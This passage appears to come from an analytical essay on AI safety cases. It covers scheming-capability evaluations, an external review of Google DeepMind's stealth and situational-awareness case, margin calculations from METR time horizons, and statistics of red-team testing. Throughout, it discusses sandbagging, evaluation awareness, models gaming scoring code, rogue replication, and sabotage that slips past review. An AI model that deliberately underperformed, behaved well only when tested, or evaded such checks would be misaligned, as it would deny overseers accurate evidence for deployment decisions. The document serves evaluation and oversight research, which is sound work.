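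Google DeepMind used most of these tests again for Gemini 3 Pro, which passed one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness. These results affected how the company interpreted outside testers' finding that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. It judged this tendency very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. In the same report, Google DeepMind calls this line of research nascent and says it has no explicit criteria for accepting risk on the basis of these tests. But it still gives the results credit by using them to discount evidence of deception.

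### The external review

Barrett and colleagues assessed the Gemini 2.5 Pro case as if it supported a decision to deploy. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft of the paper, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

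They asked three questions about the test evidence. Do the tasks capture the capability in question (proxy validity)? Do the results show that the model is bad at the tasks (performance)? And can we infer from them what the model could do in deployment (transfer)? They answered these by considering whether the observed failures would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

Some invented numbers show why the answers can differ. Suppose a model that isn't stealthy fails a set of tests 95% of the time, and a model that is stealthy on tasks like those tested fails 20% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a failure should become 83% confident that the model isn't stealthy on such tasks. But a model might be stealthy only in deployment, where it has more tools and a memory of earlier work. If such a model would fail the tests 70% of the time, the same failure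 raises confidence that the model isn't stealthy in deployment from 50% to only 58%.

Barrett and colleagues gave verbal ratings instead of numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks themselves, but weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They gave the same ratings to the corresponding claims about situational awareness.

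The reviewers found that only two of the five stealth evaluations provided much evidence. Another required long-term strategy, so a model could fail it by being bad at planning. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks were variations on one problem, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish unless it changes a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Most tasks also took place in a single session, while a deployed model might build up knowledge of its surroundings over many sessions or receive it in its instructions. Evidence on whether proxy tasks predict real outcomes could raise or lower these ratings.

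The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the threat model, particularly to its premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither incident required exceptional stealth, because a single change passed the normal checks and did its damage before anyone could stop it.

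The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to the premise as written. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than the $1 billion the reviewers use as their financial definition of severe harm. Both were accidents. They show that one bad change can get through, but companies make an enormous number of changes, and a saboteur might need considerable skill to choose one that both escaped review and caused a disaster. The examples do show that a saboteur may have to stay hidden only until the change takes effect. Top human-level stealth therefore seems too high a minimum, and the less stealth a model needs, the less reassuring it is that the model failed these tests.

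Barrett and colleagues also question whether a model needs both capabilities. A model with little situational awareness could get the facts it needs from its instructions, and one with little stealth might persuade employees to relax their supervision. The answer depends on the deployment, which the safety case describes vaguely. "Internal" use could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

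### Whether behavioural tests are enough

The review's most general objection is that behavioural tests of a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody can inspect, can't by themselves justify a high-stakes decision. The reviewers say that safety-critical industries often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion and know of no way to demonstrate this with black-box testing alone. By the formula behind the 59 reactor runs, reaching 95% confidence would take about three billion random tests without a failure. The reviewers support this objection with earlier papers that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-wrote.

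The one-in-a-billion figure seems to me a poor fit for inability arguments because it describes how often a system fails at something it normally does correctly. A model that lacks a skill lacks it every time, so a few well-chosen tests can be convincing if the model is far from succeeding. For example, we can conclude that GPT-2 can't break into a company without running three billion trials. It is harder to establish whether the tasks represent the skill, and Barrett and colleagues say that validity and transfer are the main points in dispute.

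A second, more persuasive part of the objection is that the tests record only what the model did, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that understands its situation and chooses not to act on it. This matters less for misuse, where evaluators only have to get as much out of the model as human attackers could, than for the scheming case, which is supposed to hold even if the model is working against its developer. To trust a test of the model's awareness, Phuong and colleagues have to assume that the model isn't aware enough to manipulate the test, and Barrett and colleagues found that they had used no technique to rule out sandbagging.

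Comparing scores across models partly avoids this circularity. Early models are presumably too weak to sandbag, so if scores rise gradually from one model to the next, an unexpected drop would stand out. Such a drop can still be hard to interpret. In Google DeepMind's own results, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on many of the stealth and situational-awareness challenges, although it did better on several other kinds of task. Chance could explain this, or the tasks may measure the wrong thing. This drop isn't evidence of sandbagging, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

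Phuong and colleagues had acknowledged many of these problems. According to the review, they noted that their tasks might be too hard or too specific, that sandbagging, evaluation awareness or later improvements in scaffolding could make the results too low, and that their human baselines were few and noisy. They also recognised that AI systems might work faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm and receive weaker supervision. They still expected the case to hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues raise some new doubts, including about the overlap between the tasks and the counterexamples to the threat model. But their main complaint is that Phuong and colleagues listed known weaknesses without estimating how much risk each one leaves or explaining why that risk is acceptable. The reviewers are right about this, because a reader of the case can see where it might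 be wrong but can't tell how likely that is.

Google DeepMind's documents from before the review contain a partial answer. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and illustrative. If the case was a research exercise, weak support for its conclusion is unsurprising and does no harm. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the case was a research exercise or whether it had influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This defence is less convincing for Gemini 3 Pro, where the company used the same reasoning to judge that deception was unlikely to lead to severe harm. Version 3.1 of the framework lists misalignment, along with misuse and AI research, as a risk that has capability levels and a mitigation approach. Google DeepMind says it also monitors the reasoning and actions of its later model,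 Gemini 4 Argon.

The reviewers propose two ways to repair the inability argument itself. Google DeepMind could test the whole system that its staff use, including the tools, memory and software that organises the model's work. Or it could keep the existing tests and claim only that the model fails tasks of this kind without those additions.

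## Calculating the margin

A developer can supply the estimates that Barrett and colleagues found missing by starting from the measured capability, adding an allowance for each way the true figure might be higher, and checking whether the total is still below the threshold.

### The gap and the allowances

Most errors in measuring capability multiply the result. Better tools might triple the length of job a model can manage, whether it managed one hour before or ten. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and with base-2 logarithms the unit is a doubling. If *T* is the threshold and *M* the measured value, the developer can claim a margin when

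log₂ *T* − log₂ *M* > *s* + *e* + *p* + *g*.

The term *s* allows for sampling error, since another set of tasks or attempts might have given a higher result. The term *e* is the elicitation gap, and *p* is proxy error, the amount by which the test might understate the model's ability to cause the real harm. The term *g* is growth before the next test, calculated as the number of days until that test divided by capability's doubling time in days. This growth comes from better tools and further fine-tuning if the safety case covers a single released model, or from the trend between successive models if it covers whatever the developer builds next.

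In the invented intrusion example, the model completed half of the four-hour jobs and the threshold was 40 hours, so the gap is a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. The earlier figure of 12 hours allowed only for elicitation (a factor of three, or 1.6 doublings). Suppose the evaluators used so few tasks that the true value could be twice as high, and that stolen passwords could make a real network 1.25 times easier to break into. The highest plausible capability is then 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.25 = 30 hours, which leaves 0.4 doublings before capability reaches the threshold. If capability doubles every four months, the margin lasts about 50 days.

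The formula needs a measure on which ratios are meaningful. Hours of skilled work roughly qualify, but most test scores don't. A model that goes from 40% to 80% on a test hasn't necessarily become twice as capable, and its score can't rise above 100% however capable it becomes.

### Whether to add the allowances

Suppose each of the four allowances is one doubling, and each error has a 5% chance of exceeding its allowance. Adding the allowances gives a margin of four doublings, a factor of 16. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance that their total is that large is only about 1 in 2,000, because an unlucky choice of tasks rarely coincides with an unusually large elicitation gap and unusually fast growth. A margin this wide would deny credit to many models that are comfortably below the threshold. The standard method for independent errors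 is to take the square root of the sum of the squared allowances. This gives a margin of two doublings, a factor of four, which the total error has a 5% chance of exceeding.

The square-root method reduces only the uncertainty. If the trend predicts one doubling before the next test, the developer has to count that doubling in full and can apply the method only to the uncertainty about whether growth will be faster.

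The errors may also share causes. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the 5% allowance rises from two doublings to 3.2, a factor of about nine. If all four errors are perfectly correlated, the allowance rises to four doublings, which is what simple addition gives. A developer that can't show its errors are independent should therefore add them.

Even adding the allowances together can be too optimistic, because one cause can make all of them too small. If a model deliberately underperforms, evaluators will measure too low a value. Better tools will also seem to make little difference, and evaluators may conclude that progress has slowed. Adding their estimates of *e* and *g* won't correct the low measurement, because the same behaviour has distorted both estimates.

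Rare, large errors cause a different problem. If one allowance has a 4% chance of being seriously wrong, an evaluator who plans for all but the worst 5% of cases will ignore that risk. But with four such allowances and independent errors, the chance that at least one is seriously wrong is about 15%. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on software exploits was an error of this kind.

### Time horizon

METR has developed a measure that suits this calculation. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, times them on the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as a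 task's length. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The parameter β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, because models usually complete the tasks they are capable of several times faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR times are new to the project.

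The estimated time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2h42m and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The same curve implies that the model would succeed one time in five on tasks of about 14.6 hours. An attacker who can try repeatedly and can tell when an attempt has worked might care more about the 14.6-hour figure. But retrying helps less than the curve suggests. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so extra attempts helped only on the rest. An AI system running a research programme for months would need high reliability, so its 50% horizon would overstate what it could do. A developer should choose the success rate when it sets the threshold, before it sees any results.

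In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to calculate that the longest horizon of any model had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On the old set, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days. The new tasks alone raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, or 0.6 doublings.

A main contributor to the original time horizon study, writing for METR (2026), said that many people overstate the precision of time horizon measurements. In March, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks contributes the most error, often a factor of two in either direction. Task lengths are uncertain too. When METR has no human times for a task, a researcher estimates its length, and about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value. Only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours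 or more have measured human times. Correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the 50% horizons of the most capable models by around 30%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. Fitting other reasonable curves to the results would lower recent horizons by up to 35%.

Most of these corrections therefore suggest that the published 50% horizons are too high. That is reassuring for a safety case, but a developer shouldn't count the possible overestimate as extra margin while the correction might be zero.

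### The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR published an assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that contains most parts of the margin calculation. METR asked whether the model, or anything OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could pose either of two dangers. The first was speeding up AI researchers by more than ten times. The second was "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains the resources it needs to run independently of humans and avoids being shut down.

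METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2h42m on 170 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1h15m to 5h50m. GPT-5 had scored 2h17m. The top of the interval is 2.2 times the measured value, so the allowance for sampling error is 1.1 doublings.

METR then looked for reasons the measured value might be much too low. An AI monitor checked 385 runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and flagged 27. Human reviewers confirmed 14 cases, which METR scored as failures. If METR had scored them as successes, the horizon would have been about 3h50m.

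Reviewers also read many of the failed runs and found seven broken or ambiguous tasks. Excluding them raised the horizon to 3h28m. METR pointed out that this procedure is biased because nobody looked for faults in tasks the model had passed. It also noted that GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models still held. That is less helpful for a claim of margin, because both horizons move closer to a fixed threshold.

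With both changes, the horizon was 5h15m, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. Separately, the changes multiply the horizon by about 1.4 and 1.3. Applying both factors would give 4h55m, and the difference from 5h15m is tiny compared with the sampling error. The upper end of 17.4 hours is harder to dismiss, although it comes from an analysis that treats cheating as honest work and removes only tasks the model had failed. METR thought the result still looked "far from concerning".

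METR also tried other scaffolds. OpenAI's own coding software, Codex, produced a horizon of less than an hour on a similar set of tasks, and a simple scaffold that condenses the model's earlier work when its memory fills up also seemed to do worse than METR's own. The model could use up to 32 million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) on each attempt, but gained little beyond five million. Neither result suggests a large elicitation gap, though a better scaffold might still exist.

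The tasks might have been too easy to register a much higher horizon. To check this, METR constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. This composite scored about ten hours, or 15h35m without the faulty tasks, so the test could have shown a score well above 2h42m.

Finally, METR looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. It found none, but called this evidence weak. In earlier work, its monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging reasoning.

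### What METR took on trust

Several of these conclusions depend on statements from OpenAI. The company told METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the measured capabilities fitted the trend it expected from increases in training computation, and it had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed;
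- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results, and had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically;
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it do security-critical work without some human oversight.

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind its forecast. METR published a summary of this information and said it had assumed the information was true without independently verifying it. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, although METR said it did not change any conclusions as a result.

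The allowance for elicitation relies heavily on these statements. METR could try a few scaffolds in the two weeks it had, but OpenAI's researchers would know about better ones. However, the word "drastically" leaves room for doubt. If an internal tool only doubled the horizon, OpenAI might reasonably not have counted that as drastic, yet it would use up one doubling of the margin.

### Six months ahead

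To project OpenAI's progress, METR repeatedly resampled its existing data. For each sample, it calculated the model's horizon and how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, and extended the trend from that earlier date. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date as the worst case, which was 13h25m by April 2026. METR thought that most other projection methods would give results under 20 hours, which it used as its outer limit.

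METR judged that even a model with a 50% time horizon of 20 hours would probably not be dangerous in either of the two ways. The model would fail at least half the time on longer tasks, and its 80% horizon might be only about five hours. To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with minimal supervision, since checking and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it. METR made no allowance for proxy error because, in its experience, benchmarks overstate what models can do in the real world.

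METR didn't say where the dangerous level begins, only that it is above 20 hours. Using 20 hours in place of the threshold gives a cautious estimate of how long the margin would last:

| Starting horizon | Factor to 20 hours | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2h42m (measured value) | 7.4 | 566 days | 378 days | 257 days |
| 5h50m (top of interval) | 3.4 | 348 days | 233 days | 158 days |
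| 17h24m (top of interval with cheating counted and faulty tasks removed) | 1.15 | 39 days | 26 days | 18 days |

METR wanted to cover about 240 days, which is six months plus 60 days for unreleased models. The measured value passes at all three rates, but the top of the interval passes only at the slowest. METR published the two faster rates after this report.

METR's worst case was lower than this partly because METR combined the uncertainties instead of adding them. To reach 13h25m in mid-April, about 207 days after the assumed starting date, the time horizon would have to double about every 90 days from the measured value, or about every 172 days from the top of the interval, 5h50m. METR's figure therefore allows for fast growth or a badly underestimated starting point, but not for both in full. Allowing fully for both, by starting from 5h50m and doubling every 89 days, would give about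 29 hours.

Leaving out that combination is reasonable if growth and measurement error are independent. But all of METR's samples came from the same tasks and the same history of releases, so none could include a sudden break in the trend. METR acknowledged that an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or a particularly large increase in computation could make the projection wrong, and that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

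### How the projection held up

METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its public results on 10 April 2026. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news item by Smith that is labelled as AI-generated, gives the model's horizon as 5.7 hours under METR's usual scoring and about 13 hours if cheating counts as success. The first figure is less than half the projected worst case, and the second is just below it. METR measured GPT-5.4 on the newer tasks, which had raised the horizons of several recent models, so the comparison probably understates the projection's margin slightly.

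This supports the forecast for OpenAI, but only for released models. METR's public results can't show whether OpenAI was using a more capable model internally, a possibility the 60-day allowance was meant to cover. The next measurement, in June, was much less clear. Estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating, and METR considered none of them robust (METR, 2026).

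Anthropic's models improved faster. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11h59m, and in May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. These results don't contradict the projection, which was only about OpenAI, but 13h25m would have been wrong as a limit for the whole industry within six months. The Mythos result doesn't show whether the model's horizon was above 20 hours, because METR considers measurements over 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. A developer can't use the formula to claim a margin when *M* is only a minimum.

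For Opus 4.6, the gap to 20 hours was a factor of 1.7, or 0.7 doublings. Sampling error is often around one doubling, so the evidence couldn't support a claim that the model was below 20 hours, even before any allowance for elicitation or growth. The dangerous level may be much higher than 20 hours, but a developer would have to argue for a higher figure. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, which does not mean METR found the model dangerous.

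### When the margin is too small

Anthropic had faced a small margin in another domain in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The system card describes an uplift trial in which people tried to write plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who had the model's help did considerably better than those with only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for its stronger AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

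Sampling error can easily eliminate this kind of margin. Suppose that in a trial, people with only the internet score 30% on average and people with the model score 60%, so the measured uplift is a factor of two. The developer has set its threshold at a factor of three, which leaves a gap of 0.58 doublings. If each average has a standard error of six percentage points, as it might with small groups, the 95% interval for the uplift extends to about 3.1. That is above the threshold, so the developer can't claim any margin.

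Most of the uncertainty comes from the comparison group, which did not have the model. Six points is a fifth of that group's score but only a tenth of the other group's, so recruiting more people for the comparison group would narrow the interval most. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so this trial could not show an uplift above 3.3 even if the true uplift were much larger.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology but concluded that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement. Its decisions about ChatGPT agent had also differed by domain. On software tasks, METR had measured a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max less than one-seventh as long as one METR still considered safe.

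## What a limited number of tests can show

The margin calculation starts from a measured value, but in many safety tests the failure being measured never occurs. Evaluators may send a model thousands of requests for dangerous help and get no dangerous answers. The model's rate of dangerous answers could still be above zero, because the next request might have produced one. The number of tests limits how low a rate the developer can claim.

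Let *p* be the chance that a single trial produces a failure, which here means a harmful output. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a model with a failure rate of 3/*n* would still produce a clean result about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use

95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

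and call it the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication. The reasoning is the same as for Wilks's 59 reactor runs, since 3/59 is about 5%.

After 300 clean trials, a developer can claim a failure rate below 1%. To claim a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million clean trials, and at that rate a billion uses would still produce about 1,000 failures. Buhl and colleagues sketched a far more demanding safety case, in which the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people must stay below one in ten million. If people use the model a billion times a year and every use carries the same risk, the risk per use would have to be below one in 10^16. Supporting that by testing alone would take 3 × 10^16 clean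 trials, equal to 30 million years of use.

OpenAI can run unusually large tests because it has records of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how the company takes ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Even so, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Before checking the real data on GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. Their check found none, but a behaviour just below that limit could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

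### The evidence in a clean result

The rule of three gives a bound but doesn't show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Under the riskier hypothesis, the model produces harmful output at a rate *p*. Under the safer one, the rate is half that. The chance of *n* harmless answers is (1 − *p*)^*n* in the first case and (1 − *p*/2)^*n* in the second, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

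Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the riskier hypothesis after the test are the odds before it multiplied by Λ. At a 1% harm rate, each harmless answer multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. It therefore takes 138 harmless answers to halve the odds and 458 to cut them tenfold. For rarer harms, the numbers increase roughly in proportion:

| Harm rate under the riskier hypothesis | Clean prompts to halve its odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
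|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the harm rate in question is 0.1%, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. That would lower someone's confidence in the riskier hypothesis only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

Kaur's paper is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group, but its main results are easy to check and the figures above are correct. The results depend on which hypotheses are compared. A developer whose tests cut the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate tenfold has good evidence for the lower rate, but even that rate would mean five million harmful outputs in a billion uses. Comparing the riskier hypothesis with a rate of zero instead makes each clean prompt count about twice as much. The 520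 prompts then give a ratio of 0.59 at the 0.1% rate, which is still weak evidence.

Kaur claims that, at a 1% harm rate, finding no harmful outputs on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than finding one. The arithmetic is right, but both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the riskier hypothesis predicts about five harmful outputs and the safer one predicts between two and three.

The costs of error determine how small the ratio has to be. With the hypothetical costs used earlier, going without safeguards made sense only if the chance of dangerous capability was below 0.5%. A developer starting from even odds would need about 1,050 clean prompts to get below that threshold if the riskier rate is 1%, and about 106,000 if it is 0.01%. Both figures assume that a rate half as high would be acceptable.

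### Better tests instead of larger ones

A clean result on rare harms is weak evidence of safety because safe and dangerous models both give harmless answers to nearly every prompt. Each trial provides more evidence if the two kinds of model behave differently on the test. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one run of the test draws harmful output from a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from a safe one. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean runs, for a dangerous model relative to a safe one, is [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*.

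In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a campaign by skilled testers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. Matching that with ordinary prompts at a 0.1% harm rate would take about 4,400 of them. If the testers instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, five unsuccessful campaigns would be weaker evidence of safety than one in the first case, because each failure would do little to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. A high success rate is therefore not enough to make an attack's failure informative.

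A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the testers choose each prompt after seeing the previous answer. A second trial requires a different team to start again without the first team's results.

Evaluators can estimate *q*₁ by running the test on a reference model that they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires models that evaluators know are safe.

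### When tests are not independent

Test sets often contain many prompts written from one template. If the model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others, so the later refusals add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.6%. This correction is approximate, and where the correlation matters, Kaur recommends a statistical model of the groups.

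Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how grouping responses by prompt can make a published result hard to interpret. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and found that four prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It did not report how many responses were harmful, so a reader can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

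However, similar prompts aren't always redundant. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the open model Llama-3.1-8B, the most successful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to about one in 700. Evaluators can't judge the correlation between similar prompts from their wording, so they have to measure it.

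Errors in scoring can affect every trial. Williams and colleagues used the same AI graders to score the simulated conversations and the real ones that followed. If the graders can't recognise some kind of deception, they will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. Running twice as many trials would make up for graders that miss half of all harmful outputs at random, but more trials can't make up for graders that always miss the same kind.

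Running more tests also does not correct a flaw in the test environment. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

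The most serious dependence arises if a model recognises the test and decides to behave well throughout. All its answers then follow from one decision, so thousands of them may provide little more evidence than one. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would do this, it has at least a 10% chance of producing a clean result however many prompts the evaluators use, so Λ can't fall below 0.1. A developer who needs a Λ of 0.01 can't reach it by extending the test, and has to show that such behaviour is very unlikely or use evidence the model can't control.

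### Forecasting rare failures

Evaluators usually record one answer to each prompt, which doesn't show how likely the model was to give a harmful one. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When they took only the model's most predictable answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced harmful output, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

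In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such hidden probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. Their "elicitation probability" is the chance that a given query produces the behaviour of concern. They study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries, because most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

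Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for many distributions −log *Q*(*n*) falls by the same proportion each time *n* increases tenfold. Jones and colleagues estimate this proportion from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the trend. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. In base 10, −log *Q*(*n*) has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases in *n* would reduce it to about 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 1.7%, far higher than that of any query in the test.

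For misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to predict the risk in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on average behaviour.

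Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but omits every other way of giving the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

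A safety case that uses this method must assume that the trend continues and that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues tested the first assumption over at most three orders of magnitude, while a deployment of billions of queries could require extrapolating over six or more. They did not test the second assumption, which may be reasonable for ordinary users but fails for attackers who change their queries after seeing what works.

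Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence with estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They then used estimates from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so this was a much shorter extrapolation. The requests also came from just 309 originals, so if the split was random, nearly every request in the second group would have had a rewording of the same original in the first. The result supports the new estimates more than it supports forecasts to deployment scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language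 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also offers better estimates for individual queries, which could serve as inputs to such forecasts.

Another method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of random prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of similar prompts above that level pass a second, and 10% of those pass a third, the probability of reaching the third level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, sometimes with only 200 queries. The method requires a scale that measures how close an answer came to the rare event, as length does here. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities don't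 estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer may have reasons to think that a system is safe before testing it, and taking them into account can reduce the number of tests needed. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and when tests produce no failures, the conclusion may depend heavily on details of the prior that the analyst chose for convenience.

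Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The analyst states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some goal. Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars.

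Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at or below a goal *g*, and let *b* be the higher rate that the analyst wants to rule out. After failure-free testing, the worst case puts all the favourable belief exactly at *g*. It puts all the unfavourable belief just above *b*, where a system that misses the target is hardest to distinguish from one that meets it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *b*, the analyst needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes about

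*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*b* − *g*)

trials without a failure.

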